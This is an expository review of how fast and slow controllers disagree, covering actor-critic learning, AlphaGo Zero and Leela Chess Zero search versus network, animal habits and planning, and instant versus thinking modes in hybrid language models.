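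Konda and Tsitsiklis, in *On Actor-Critic Algorithms*, state this as a condition on the learning rates. Both rates shrink over time, and the ratio of the actor's rate to the critic's must fall towards zero. For example, the critic's rate at update k could be 1/k^0.6 and the actor's 1/k. The rates are equal at the first update, but by update 100,000 the actor's is 100 times smaller. Under this and other conditions, they prove that the policy keeps coming arbitrarily close to points where small changes bring no further improvement, though such a point need not be the best policy.

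They also show that the critic doesn't have to get every value right. An actor with few adjustable parameters can change its policy in only a few ways, so the critic needs to estimate only the part of the values that bears on those changes. Errors in the rest do not affect what the actor learns.

An agent can still learn when the speeds are reversed. *Actor-Critic or Critic-Actor?* (Bhatnagar, Borkar and Guin, 2022) makes the actor fast and the critic slow, so the actor nearly always chooses the best action according to the current estimates while those estimates slowly improve. The paper proves that this version also converges when the agent stores a separate number for every situation. The proof requires the critic's learning rate to shrink faster than the actor's, the reverse of Konda and Tsitsiklis's condition. In simulations with up to 10,000 situations, the reversed version performed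 about as well as the usual one.

Learning is less stable with neural networks, because correcting one estimate also changes others. Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018), in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, tested this on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. A common technique computes the critic's learning targets from a slowly changing copy of the networks. With the actor held fixed, the critic's estimates settled with or without the slow copy. When the actor was also learning, the estimates diverged unless the copy changed slowly, which showed that the instability came from the actor and critic learning from each other.

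They also had the actor update only once for every two updates of the critic. Removing this delay from their full algorithm lowered the average score from 3,305 to 2,407 on Hopper and from 4,185 to 3,754 on Ant, a four-legged robot, but slightly raised it on two other robots.

### Values that are too high

Fujimoto and colleagues mainly aimed to reduce overestimation, which can arise even when the critic's errors average zero. Suppose two actions are each worth 5, and the critic's estimate of each is equally likely to be 4 or 6. At least one estimate will be 6 in three cases out of four, so the higher of the two averages 5.5. An agent that learns from the higher estimate will overvalue the situation by 0.5 on average, and temporal-difference learning passes the excess back to earlier situations. An actor that follows the critic's scores has a similar effect, because it moves towards actions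 the critic overrates.

To measure the error, Fujimoto and colleagues trained a standard actor-critic program for a million steps on Hopper and on Walker2d, a two-legged robot. They compared the critic's average estimate over 10,000 situations with the rewards the actor then earned in 1,000 episodes. The estimates were clearly too high on both robots.

Their remedy was to train two critics and learn from the lower of their estimates. This can make the estimates too low, but the actor avoids underrated actions, so those errors spread less. Without this remedy, the full algorithm's average score fell from 4,185 to 850 on Ant and from 3,305 to 1,837 on Hopper. On HalfCheetah, however, it rose slightly, from 9,533 to 9,793, so the harm from overestimation depends heavily on the task.

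Newer algorithms still need safeguards against overestimated values. *Stochastic Actor-Critic* (2026) traces overestimation to uncertainty in the critic's learning targets and lowers the targets according to that uncertainty. *Distributional value gradients for stochastic environments* (2026) discards the largest predicted values before learning from the rest, and reports much worse performance without this step.

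Actor and critic share the error when an action's reward is overestimated, and an agent that can act may correct it by trying that action. An underestimated action may stay underestimated because the actor avoids it, much as a rat's cached value for pressing a lever stays outdated if the rat never presses it.

### Actors that make poor use of their critics

An agent that learns only from a fixed record of past behaviour cannot try an action to check its value. Park, Frans and colleagues (2024), in *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, asked whether such agents do badly because of their critics or their actors. They first trained each critic without an actor, then used the same critic to train actors in different ways. The comparison took 15,488 runs in eight simulated environments, including walking robots, mazes and a kitchen.

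One training method has the actor imitate recorded actions, giving more weight to those the critic scores highly. Another moves the actor towards actions the critic scores higher, while keeping it close to the recorded behaviour. On a walking task with one type of critic, imitation scored 99 and the second method scored 191, so the critic must have contained information that the imitating actor did not use. The second method did about as well as imitation or better in 15 of 16 combinations of task and critic.

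The actor and critic can disagree partly because imitation restricts the actor to the range of recorded actions. If every recorded action turns a joint by 10 to 20 degrees, the actor will not learn to turn it by 25, even if the critic gives 25 a higher score. More training of the same kind wouldn't remove this disagreement. Imitation also trains the actor to match the recorded actions, which is a different goal from maximizing reward.

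Park and colleagues then adjusted the actor's choices during testing, with no further training of either part:

a ← a + β∇Q(s, a)

Here a is a numerical action, such as the force on a joint, and β is the size of the adjustment. The gradient ∇Q(s, a) is the direction of change in the action that raises the critic's score fastest. This small adjustment improved performance on many of the tasks. This improvement is the most direct evidence in these experiments that the critic gave higher scores to actions that were better than the actor's, although a large adjustment could lead to actions that the critic overrates.

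### Saved critics that improve a language model's text

Language models provide similar evidence. Developers often train them with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning method that limits how much each update changes the policy. The situation is the text so far, which the critic scores, and the action is the next token (a word or part of one). Developers usually keep the actor and discard the critic after training.

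In *Don't throw away your value model!*, Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2023) kept the critic and used it to generate text. This critic scores only situations, but adding a token produces a known situation, the existing text plus that token. The program can therefore compare tokens by adding each one and using the critic to score the result. Liu and colleagues used these scores in a tree search that examined 50 possible continuations before choosing each token.

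In one task, the model had to continue a negative passage in a positive tone. One passage began "You can't fix one dangerous situation with one". The actor's most likely next word was "bad", but the search chose "person" and produced a positive sentence. Over the whole test, the search raised the success rate from 52.44% to 86.72%. In the reverse task, making positive passages negative, success rose from 65.28% to 91.09%.

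The result shows the value of combining a critic with planning, since more attempts alone did not produce the gain. When the actor wrote 50 complete continuations and the critic picked one, success on the first task was 51.47%, no better than the actor alone. Training the actor for longer also gave lower success than the search, and using the critic to choose each token without looking further ahead gave much lower success. The result is therefore only weak evidence that the critic alone had better preferences than the actor.

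The search helped less on other tasks. It cut a measure of toxic language by 34%, but raised accuracy on common-sense questions only from 58.69% to 59.11%. It also made text generation up to about 100 times slower.

Critics have since proved useful for mathematical reasoning. *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) reports that searching with a value model improved the answers of a small PPO-trained model more than voting among its answers did. However, critics are difficult to train for long answers. *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (2025) found that starting the critic as a copy of a reward model, which scores complete responses, made the actor's answers much shorter and lowered its performance.

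Two papers from 2026 measured how well PPO critics track changes in value as a response develops. *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (2026) estimated the true value at intermediate points by having the model finish the response many times from each one. These values changed sharply from point to point, but the critic's predictions stayed comparatively flat. *TPPO* (2026) measured how often the critic got the direction of change right. A standard critic did so 50.51% of the time, which is about chance. A redesigned critic beat another standard critic by only two to three percentage points.

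A critic like this is little help in judging whether a particular reasoning step was good. Liu and colleagues' critic probably had an easier task, because the tone of a short passage is often apparent before it ends. Training may also be part of the problem. *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* improved both the critic and the actor by training the critic on only three well-separated points in each response, since the critic learns nearly the same thing from neighbouring points.

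### Training without a critic

Many recent reasoning models have no critic. In group-relative methods, the model writes several answers to the same question, and the program compares each answer's reward with the group average. If two of eight answers are correct and earn 1 while the others earn 0, the average is 0.25. Each correct answer counts as 0.75 better than expected, and each wrong one as 0.25 worse. Some versions also rescale these numbers. Every token in an answer gets the same credit, including any mistakes in a correct answer.

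Actor-only learning is much older than language models. According to Konda and Tsitsiklis, its estimates of how to improve the policy are noisy, and it does not carry over what the agent learned under earlier policies. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) finds similar problems in language models. The average reward of eight answers is a poor estimate of value at individual points within an answer, and methods with a critic learn more from the same number of samples.

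Evidence about actors and critics doesn't apply to a model trained without a critic. Any conflict between such a model's quick and reasoned answers must have a source other than a mismatch between actor and critic.

### Estimation error or conflict

In agents that have a critic, the actor and critic have different tasks. *Bi-Level Policy Optimization with Nyström Hypergradients* (2025) describes the actor as maximizing reward and the critic as minimizing its own prediction error, purely to help the actor. A critic that correctly predicts the agent will fail has performed its task perfectly. A critic that scores situations is therefore more like a measuring instrument than a rival controller, and its mistakes are estimation errors.

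Critics that score actions can meet the standard for disagreement. In experiments by Park and colleagues and by Liu and colleagues, they also influenced the final choice, but through a rule the researchers added. In ordinary use, the actor chooses alone. A low score from the critic changes the actor's behavior only after further training, and does not slow or override the current choice.

Persistent conflict between actor and critic is harder to find. *Dissecting Discrete Soft Actor-Critic* (2025) analyses agents that receive a bonus for varying their actions. If the actor and critic weight this bonus differently, part of the critic's error remains however long training continues. That part is zero when the weights match. But using different weights amounts to giving the actor and critic slightly different rewards, so this isn't a conflict between parts with the same reward.

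The best candidate for persistent conflict between actor and critic is an actor stuck at a local peak in the critic's scores. *Actor-Free Continuous Control via Structurally Maximizable Q-Functions* (2025) notes that actors trained by following the critic's gradient find only locally optimal actions. Suppose the critic correctly gives a steering angle of 10 degrees a score of 5, 20 degrees a score of 3 and 30 degrees a score of 9. Every small change from 10 degrees may lower the score, so an actor there stays, although the critic scores 30 degrees much higher. This disagreement meets the definition of persistent conflict because it remains even when the critic's values are accurate and training on the same reward continues. The conflict is still very limited, because nothing in the agent pushes it towards 30 degrees.

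### Actor and critic in the striatum

In an animal, a critic's estimate may influence behaviour more directly than in an artificial agent. In *Actions, Policies, Values, and the Basal Ganglia*, Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005) describe a proposal that the ventral striatum is a critic and the dorsal striatum an actor. Dopamine neurons in one part of the midbrain would train the critic, and those in a neighbouring part would train the actor. The two groups appeared to respond very similarly, as expected if they carried the same error. Rodent recordings and human brain scans designed to separate learning about values from learning about actions also supported the proposal.

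In this account, the actor and the critic both belong to the habit system. When a rat presses a lever for food it no longer wants, the planner conflicts with both, because the critic's stored values are as outdated as the actor's preferences.

The critic scores situations, so its values don't specify which lever the actor should press. But Daw and colleagues suggest that these values could also drive Pavlovian responses, which depend on what a situation predicts. The critic would then compete with the actor it trains. In the experiment where pecking cancelled the food, the critic's value for the light would make a pigeon peck, while the same prediction errors trained its actor to hold back. This interference requires a direct connection from value to behaviour, which ordinary actor-critic programs lack.

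Later dopamine recordings fit the proposal less well. Tsutsui-Kimura and colleagues found no dopamine dip in the dorsolateral striatum of mice after disappointing outcomes, and Greenstreet and colleagues found a dopamine signal in the tail of the striatum that hardly depended on reward. If the actor does not receive the critic's negative errors, then on the third trial in the table the critic's estimate would still fall to 1.625, but the actor's preference for going right would stay at 0.5 instead of dropping to −0.125. An animal with such an actor could keep choosing an action after its critic's estimate had fallen, though neither experiment tested whether mice do this.

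## Fast policy and tree search in AlphaGo Zero, and whether shared training ends disagreement

A critic usually affects an agent's choices only through later training, but many programs that play board games have two processes that can each choose the next move. AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that the AI company DeepMind introduced in 2017, has a neural network that proposes a move immediately and a search that examines possible continuations before choosing a move. The only reward is 1 for winning a game and −1 for losing it. DeepMind (2017) describes the program as its own teacher because the network learns to predict the moves that the search chooses. If shared training can bring two controllers into agreement, it should do so in AlphaGo Zero.

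### How the search improves on the network's first choice

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes a network that takes a position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. The move probabilities are the fast controller, since the program could play the most probable move without searching.

The slow controller is a Monte Carlo tree search, which runs many simulations from the current position. At each step of a simulation, it follows the move with the highest total of

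Q(s, a) + U(s, a), where U(s, a) is proportional to P(s, a) / (1 + N(s, a))

P is the network's probability for the move, N is the number of simulations that have already tried it, and Q is the average evaluation of the positions they reached. The search tries moves with a high P early, but U shrinks each time a move is tried, so the choice gradually depends more on Q. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and that evaluation updates Q for every move that led there.

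Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 0.8 and move B 0.2, and U equals P/(1 + N). The first simulation tries A, which has the higher total, 0.8. The network evaluates the resulting position at −0.3, so A's total falls to −0.3 + 0.4 = 0.1. This is below B's total of 0.2, so the second simulation tries B. If the positions after B average 0.5, B's total stays above 0.5 and all later simulations go to B. After ten simulations, B has nine visits and A has one, and the search plays B.

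The network's initial output ranked B low, but the evidence for B came from the same network's evaluations of later positions. The search improves on the first choice because a move's consequences are often easier to recognise in those positions.

### Training the network to imitate the search

AlphaGo Zero plays both sides of millions of games, using the search for every move. It then adjusts the network to reduce this quantity:

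(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖²

The first term compares the network's estimate v with the actual result z. In the second term, π(a) here means the search's probability for move a, based on the move's share of the visits, and p(a) is the network's probability for the same move. The last term keeps the network's parameters θ small. In the example, the search gives A a probability of 0.1 and B a probability of 0.9. The second term is about 1.47 for the original network and falls to 0.33 if the network learns to give the same probabilities as the search.

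The reward appears only in the first term, so it trains the network's evaluations directly but affects the move probabilities only through the search that uses those evaluations. The fast controller therefore resembles the habit system in Bogacz's model, which learns by copying the goal-directed system.

The updated network then guides a new search, which finds better moves for the network to imitate. *Policy Gradient Search* (2019) calls this a cycle of mutual improvement. The cycle should close the gap between network and search, because the network learns from the search only while the search selects different moves. The two agree once the search can no longer improve on the network's choices.

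Until then, however, each improvement in the network also improves the search. *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017), which describes the same kind of loop, explains that the search's lead over the network limits how much the network can gain in each round. The network achieves more of that possible gain when it imitates the search more closely. *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) applies this kind of loop to language models.

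### Playing strength with and without search

After 40 days of training and 29 million games, Silver and colleagues compared AlphaGo Zero using search with a player that always chose the network's most probable move. They used Elo ratings, on which a 200-point lead corresponds to about a 75% chance of winning. The network alone reached 3,055, slightly below the 3,144 of the program that beat the European champion in 2015. With search, AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185. If the Elo formula holds for a gap of 2,130 points, the network alone would win about one game in 200,000, though no one could check this by playing.

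Chess programs built on the same design show smaller gaps. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) tested AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo Zero, and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on it. The middle column below gives results when the program tries each legal move and picks the one that leads to the position its network rates best. The search used 400 simulations per move.

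| Program | Most probable move | Best evaluation after one move | Full search |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |

These ratings do not measure how often the two controllers disagree, since one bad move can lose a game. A set of 10,000 chess puzzles gives a better idea. Leela's network alone fully solved 88.6% of them, and the search fully solved 99.6%. The two must therefore have chosen different moves in at least 11% of the puzzles, although puzzles are harder than most positions in a game.

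Newer networks are stronger. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) reports that a recent Leela network is rated 2,374 when it plays its most probable move and 2,466 when it plays the move with the best evaluation. Both studies give the same reference network a rating of 2,299, so the scales should be roughly comparable. The new network alone is still almost 400 points below the older one with search. Replacing an earlier network with the new one also raised the full program's rating by over 100 points, so play with search has improved too.

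### Why imitation leaves a gap

One reason is that the network evaluates a position once, while the search evaluates many later positions before choosing a move. The search also had five seconds per move in the Go comparison, whereas each search in an earlier training run took about 0.4 seconds. A network that perfectly imitated a short search would still lose to a longer one.

*Beyond Search-Imitation* (Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski, 2026) tested the newer Leela network without search on chess problems with a forced checkmate. The network's success rate fell as the number of moves to mate increased, from 99.9% for mate in one to 92.6% for mate in three and 58.0% for mate in five.

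Miłosz and colleagues also argue that imitating a search prepares a network poorly for playing without one. The search's visit counts are only a rough guide to the best move for a player that cannot search. The training games also come from a player that can search, so they contain few of the positions that the weaker network reaches through its own mistakes.

To correct both problems, they trained the network further on games it played without search, rewarding it for the result. After about 2,000 updates, the best version's rating had risen by 16.6 ± 8.3 points, and its accuracy on a larger set of puzzles had risen from 93.9% to 94.7%. They caution that picking the best of many versions probably exaggerates the gain. Imitation may be a poor way to train the fast controller, but 2,000 updates of this further training closed very little of a gap of several hundred points.

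### When two controllers must agree

The general argument that shared training ends disagreement concerns a simpler agent. Suppose that the world never changes and has few enough situations for the agent to store a separate number for every action in each. The optimal value of an action, Q*, then satisfies

Q*(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ T(s, a, s′) max Q*(s′, a′)

Here r(s, a) is the average reward for the action, T is again the probability of each next situation, and γ is below 1. A planner that knows r and T can start with any table of values, compute the right-hand side from it, and repeat with the result. Each repetition multiplies the largest error by γ or less. If γ is 0.9 and the largest error is 4, it falls to at most 3.6 after one repetition and below 0.4 after 22. Only one table can satisfy the equation, because the calculation leaves a solution unchanged but brings any two different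 tables closer together.

A caching learner can find the same table without knowing r or T. In Q-learning, it updates the value of each action it takes:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Watkins and Dayan proved in 1992 that these values converge to Q* even if the agent chooses poorly while it learns, as long as it keeps trying every action in every situation and the learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace. The rates must sum to infinity so that the agent can correct any initial error, and their squares must have a finite sum so that chance variation averages out. A rate of 1/k on the kth trial of an action meets both requirements.

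Under these conditions, a caching learner and a planner reach the same values and can differ only in how they choose between equally good actions. They can otherwise keep disagreeing only if one of the conditions fails. In Go and chess, the rules are fixed and the search uses them exactly, so the disagreement must come from the limits of search, network or training.

### How the conditions fail

The condition that the agent keeps trying every action often fails because the planner keeps it from taking some of them. In a simplified version of the earlier lever task, each press immediately delivers a pellet that has become worthless. With a learning rate of 0.1, each press lowers the lever's cached value by 10%, so it falls from 5 to below grooming's value of 1 on the 16th press. If the planner always chooses grooming, the cached value stays at 5. If the agent presses the lever on one occasion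 in 50, the two controllers will disagree for about 800 occasions.

The experiments by Miłosz and colleagues show a similar effect in a neural network. The further training corrected the network's answers to puzzles where it had originally ranked the solution second or third, but to none where it had given the solution a probability below about 0.05. A program that learns from its own moves cannot discover that a move is good if it almost never plays it.

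Outcomes that keep changing can bring the disagreement back even if the rat presses every time. If the pellet is worth 5 for ten presses, then nothing for the next ten, and keeps alternating, the cached value eventually swings between about 3.7 and 1.3 at the same learning rate. It never falls below 1, so the caching controller always favours pressing. A planner that uses the pellet's present worth favours grooming in every worthless period, so the two disagree half the time for as long as the alternation continues. A light that signalled the worthless periods would end the disagreement, because the rat could store a separate value for pressing when the light is on.

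Exact tables are impossible in chess. Ruoss and colleagues note that virtually every new game contains many positions that never occurred in training, so a network has to generalise from similar ones. They trained networks on 15.3 billion evaluations by Stockfish, a leading chess program that relies on search. Their largest network had 270 million parameters and a rating of 2,299, compared with 2,711 for the version of Stockfish that supplied the evaluations. Networks with 9 million and 136 million parameters had ratings of 2,025 and 2,259, so the gains shrank as the networks grew, and the last doubling added only 40 points. Design also matters, since Monroe and colleagues compared small networks trained on the same games and gained 83 points by changing how the network represents the relations between squares.

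If a network has limited capacity, more training of the same kind may not end its disagreement with the search. Suppose the network cannot distinguish two types of position. The search gives a queen sacrifice a probability of 0.05 in 90% of these positions and 0.93 in the other 10%. The network minimises its average error by giving the sacrifice a probability of 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.93, or about 0.14, in all of them. It will therefore reject the sacrifice even where the search strongly favours it. Even a billion examples would not change this, because the average would stay the same.

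A network can also fail in rare situations that it can distinguish. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, examined which move a Leela network would choose if its computation stopped after each layer. In some puzzles, a middle layer ranked the winning move first, but the final output replaced it, usually with a quieter move. In a general set of puzzles, 57% of these "forgotten" puzzles required a sacrifice, compared with 26% of the puzzles the network solved.

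Sandmann and colleagues then selected 8,648 forgotten puzzles and ran the search that Leela uses in training. On average, 93.1% of the search's visits went to the winning move, so the training method would have taught the network the right answer, but positions like these had most likely never come up in training. When the researchers adjusted the network's internal activity to put less emphasis on avoiding the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles. A general preference for safe moves, which works well in ordinary games, was apparently overriding a solution the network had already found.

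In 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles, the network's evaluation disagreed with its own move probabilities: it was higher for the position after the winning move than for the position after the move the network preferred. This disagreement also interferes with planning. The full program found the winning moves if it searched long enough, but it needed more search than with move probabilities from the second-to-last layer. On puzzles that the network already solved, however, the final layer made the search more efficient.

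Training only on the rare positions can make a network play worse. Miłosz and colleagues trained one version of their network only on puzzles. Its accuracy rose to 96.8%, higher than any version trained by self-play, but its rating fell by 258 points.

The convergence argument also assumes that both controllers learn the values of actions. Habits built from repetition and Pavlovian tendencies to approach reward do not depend on learned action values, so the argument gives no reason to expect either to converge to Q*.

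### Learning from simulated experience

When a planner's choices keep the caching controller from experiencing an action's result, the planner can supply that experience through simulation. In *Competition and Cooperation Between Multiple Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Kool, Cushman and Gershman describe Dyna, an architecture Richard Sutton proposed in 1990. Between real actions, the agent uses its model of the world to imagine actions and their results, and the caching controller learns from these imagined trials by its usual rule. In the lever task, 20 imagined presses that each bring a worthless pellet lower the cached value from 5 to about 0.6 without the rat touching the lever.

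The method depends on an accurate model. If the planner's model wrongly predicts that the pellets are still good, simulated presses will keep the cached value at 5, and the controllers will agree on the wrong action. The agent also needs time to run the simulations, and they must include the relevant action.

Gershman, Markman and Otto tested this idea in people in 2014. Their task, as Kool and colleagues describe it, had three situations. In situation 1, action A led to situation 2 and action B led to situation 3. Participants learned this layout, then learned that A paid more than B. Next, they made choices only in situations 2 and 3 and learned that 3 was better. Finally, the experimenters returned them to situation 1 and told them that only their choices there would now earn money.

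An ordinary caching learner would keep preferring A because it never experienced B followed by the improved rewards of situation 3. A planner that followed the instructions would also prefer A, since the later situations no longer counted. A Dyna learner would shift towards B because simulations during the third phase would connect B with situation 3 and raise B's cached value. Participants also shifted towards B.

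Further tests also supported simulation. A distracting task during the third phase reduced the shift, but more trials in that phase made up for the distraction. A short rest before the final phase increased the shift. The same distracting task had no effect during the final choices, which suggests that people were using values they had already updated. This helps answer the objection that participants ignored the instructions and planned as if the later rewards still counted. However, it is a null result, and no one observed the simulations directly.

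Kool and colleagues suggest that Dyna could also explain why people's planned choices in the two-step task become more resistant to distraction after training. If planning has already changed the cached values, the caching controller can make the same choices without further planning.

### Habit and planning that shape each other

In Dyna, the planner trains the cache, while *Synergizing habits and goals with variational Bayes* (Han, Doya and colleagues, 2024) proposes a model in which habit and planning influence each other throughout learning and behaviour. The simulated robot has an internal variable called an intention, which a single policy turns into movement. The habit system produces a probability distribution over intentions from what the robot sees. The goal-directed system produces another distribution by searching for an intention likely to lead to a goal. The robot picks this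 goal from its memories of highly rewarded places.

Training reduces errors in predicting what the robot will see and adds a penalty for the difference between the two distributions. If both are normal distributions with the same variance, the penalty is

(difference between the means)² / (2 × variance)

With a variance of 1, a difference of 2 gives a penalty of 2, and a difference of 1 gives a penalty of 0.5. The penalty draws the habit towards intentions that serve the robot's goals. It also applies while the robot is planning, so it draws the plan towards the habit. The robot then acts on a weighted average of the two intentions, with more weight on the less uncertain one.

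The model shows how two controllers could learn to agree, but not that they would do so by themselves, because it penalizes disagreement from the start. It also does not guarantee that the habit yields to the other controller when the two differ.

Planners can also depend on cached values. In the "plan-until-habit" model that Kool and colleagues describe, a person looks a few steps ahead and uses a cached value for everything beyond. In a three-step task by Keramati and colleagues, people seemed to plan up to the second step and rely on cached values for the third. Under time pressure, they appeared to rely on cached values for the second step too. AlphaGo Zero's search similarly uses the network's evaluation at the end of each line of play.

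This arrangement can hide an error. In the original two-step lever task, a planner that searches only one step ahead predicts that pressing delivers a pellet to the tray, then uses the cached value of a waiting pellet, which is still 5. Both controllers therefore wrongly favour pressing. If the planner searches one step further, to eating the pellet, it finds a value of 0 and the controllers disagree.

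### Planning inside a network

Besides learning to reproduce the results of planning, the fast controller may also learn to plan. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) found internal mechanisms for this in a Leela network playing without search. According to Sandmann and colleagues, it showed that the network represents its own move after next and uses that move to choose its present one. In their replication, a simple program could read the later move from the network's internal activity in up to 90% of solved puzzles and 79% of forgotten ones.

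Leela's network learned by imitating a search, so it does not show that planning can develop without a planner to copy. Agents that play Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes to target squares, provide better evidence. Sandmann and colleagues cite Bush and colleagues (2025), who found planning inside an agent trained by model-free reinforcement learning. They add that the planning mechanisms identified in Sokoban agents affect what the agents do.

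We therefore cannot reliably infer how a controller chooses from how it learned. Reward alone can produce a network that looks ahead, and such a network may agree with an external planner where a simple cache would not. But the forgotten chess puzzles show that a preference learned from ordinary positions can still override the result of looking ahead.

### Transient, recurrent and permanent disagreement

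A disagreement is transient if the fast controller can represent the right choice and needs only enough relevant experience, real or simulated, to learn it. By this definition, an outdated cached value causes a transient disagreement even if the planner keeps the animal away from the lever for a long time.

Disagreement recurs if new cases arise faster than the fast controller can learn them. One example is the pellet that alternates between good and worthless. Another is AlphaGo Zero, whose network can learn the result of one search and still differ from the search in the next unfamiliar position.

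A permanent disagreement survives unlimited training on the same reward, so it meets the standard for persistent conflict. Such disagreements occur in the network that cannot distinguish two types of position, in an animal with a Pavlovian push of fixed strength, and in an animal whose repetition-based habit keeps renewing itself. They are permanent only for a particular learner and way of training, however. A larger network might tell the two types of position apart and learn when to sacrifice the queen.

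## Language models that answer at once and after reasoning

A programmer can run AlphaGo Zero's network without its search because the two are separate procedures, but a language model has only one procedure. It takes the text so far, gives every possible next token a probability, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. In instant mode, the model begins its answer immediately. In thinking mode, it first writes a chain of thought, which changes the probabilities of the possible answers because each new token depends on all the text before it. Both modes apply the same weights, the numbers that training adjusts, to different text, so their answers can differ.

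The best-documented example is Qwen3, a family of models from Alibaba. According to *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026), a Qwen3 model reasons inside a marked block before it responds. For an instant answer, the software inserts an empty block and the model continues from there. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) calls the training for this "thinking mode fusion". The developers take a model that has already learned to reason and fine-tune it on examples with reasoning and examples with an empty block, using a flag in the prompt to mark each type. The model can then answer from unfinished reasoning too, although the developers did not train it to do this.

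Some models have only one mode. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) lists a later Qwen3 model that always reasons before answering. Comparing such a model with a separate model that answers at once would compare two agents, so the relevant evidence comes from hybrid models, which have both modes in one set of weights.

### How far one reward trained both modes

A language model learns most of what its weights contain by predicting text, without reward. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* lists the later training stages for Qwen3 in order: fine-tuning on long examples of reasoning, reinforcement learning on reasoning, mode fusion, and more general reinforcement learning. The thinking mode is therefore trained with reward before the instant mode exists, and that training can affect instant answers only through the weights the two modes share. The instant mode is first trained by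 imitation, during mode fusion, and only the last stage can reward both modes.

The smaller Qwen3 models have an even weaker connection to reward. They acquire both modes by fine-tuning and distillation, in which a small model learns to match the outputs of a larger one. Any reward influences them mainly through the larger model's behaviour. Many experiments on the two modes use these small models because they take little compute to run.

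Later training does affect what a model favours. *The Value Axis* (2026) trained 50 models to prefer one word over three or four random alternatives, and measured an internal signal that seems to track how well things are going. The signal was strongest for the preferred word in 21% of trials before training, about the rate expected by chance, and in 36.2% afterwards. This is somewhat like a cached value, though a weak one. *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026) compared successive versions of one model and concluded that preference training probably used a representation of good and bad that the model already had. In both cases, the training used pairs of preferred and rejected responses instead of a numerical reward.

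"Trained by one reward" therefore fits a language model much more loosely than it fits AlphaGo Zero, which learned everything from winning and losing. But answering at once and answering after reasoning draw on nearly all the same knowledge, so when their answers differ, the cause is unlikely to be knowledge available to only one of them.

### Moral verdicts in the two modes

In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, Madur (2026) gave five hybrid models 100 moral scenarios each. Fifteen were variants of the trolley problem (whether to kill one person to save several), 25 were about values such as loyalty and fairness, and 10 were about current controversies such as autonomous weapons. Another 20 tested whether rewording a case changed the verdict, and the other 30 tested whether changing a person's nationality, race or similar features changed it.

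Each model answered each scenario three times in each mode. Madur prompted the models for a verdict, a yes-or-no judgement, a confidence rating and the ethical framework that best described the answer, followed by a few sentences of reasoning. Madur then compared the majority answers in instant and thinking modes.

| Model | Verdict changed | Framework changed | Average reasoning tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
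| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1% | 9% | 33 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1% | 10% | 532 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6% | 11% | 84 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 8% | 19% | 912 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 9% | 15% | 2,639 |

Under the standard used for rats and people, only a changed verdict counts as a disagreement between controllers. A model that approves of pulling the lever in both modes favours the same action, even if it calls this utilitarian in one mode and deontological in the other. Madur also warns that the models produced these labels themselves and that the labels may not match the reasoning behind the verdicts.

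Even the changed verdicts are partly noise. Within a single mode, a model's three answers differed on up to 7 of the 100 scenarios. Suppose a model approves of an action 70% of the time in either mode. The majority of its three answers will be approval 78% of the time, so the majorities in the two modes will differ 34% of the time even though thinking has no effect. With eleven such scenarios, the answers within a mode would vary on about seven, and the verdict would appear to change between modes on nearly four. This much noise could explain the one change each in Claude and Gemini and much of the result for GPT-5.5, but it is less likely to explain all nine changes in Qwen. The framework labels varied within a mode on 4 to 22 scenarios, so changes in those labels are even harder to attribute to thinking.

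Madur chose a light reasoning setting for each model, but Qwen still wrote 80 times as many reasoning tokens as Claude. Claude's verdicts may have been stable because it hardly reasoned at all. A lack of reasoning cannot explain Gemini's stability, but Gemini's "instant" setting minimised thinking without turning it off. Comparing the models is therefore weak evidence about which has the more unified judgement.

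In the 21 scenarios where the five models did not all agree in instant mode, the average number of agreeing pairs rose from 5.4 to 6.7 out of 10 with thinking on. Madur treats this as only suggestive because it would not remain statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. Also, these scenarios were selected because the models disagreed in instant mode, and some of that disagreement was probably chance, so agreement would tend to rise on a second attempt in either mode. The same effect could explain why four scenarios with unanimous instant verdicts each had a dissenting model after thinking.

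Madur, an independent researcher, wrote the scenarios alone, and no panel of ethicists checked them. Many are textbook cases that almost certainly appeared in the models' training data, and a model that has memorized the standard answer will give it with or without reasoning. The low rates may therefore not apply to unfamiliar dilemmas.

### Questions with a right answer

Moral scenarios can show that the two modes differ, but not which one is mistaken. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) used questions with an accepted answer. Three small Qwen3 models judged which of two responses to a request was better. The table shows how often each mode was right. Its figures appear to come from the largest model, which has 4 billion parameters.

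| Type of request | Only thinking right | Only instant right | Both right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 16.58% | 1.72% | 79.85% | 1.86% |
| Difficult chat | 22.53% | 3.96% | 56.26% | 17.25% |
| Safety | 6.15% | 2.70% | 81.54% | 9.60% |
| Ordinary chat | 2.66% | 1.82% | 93.43% | 2.10% |

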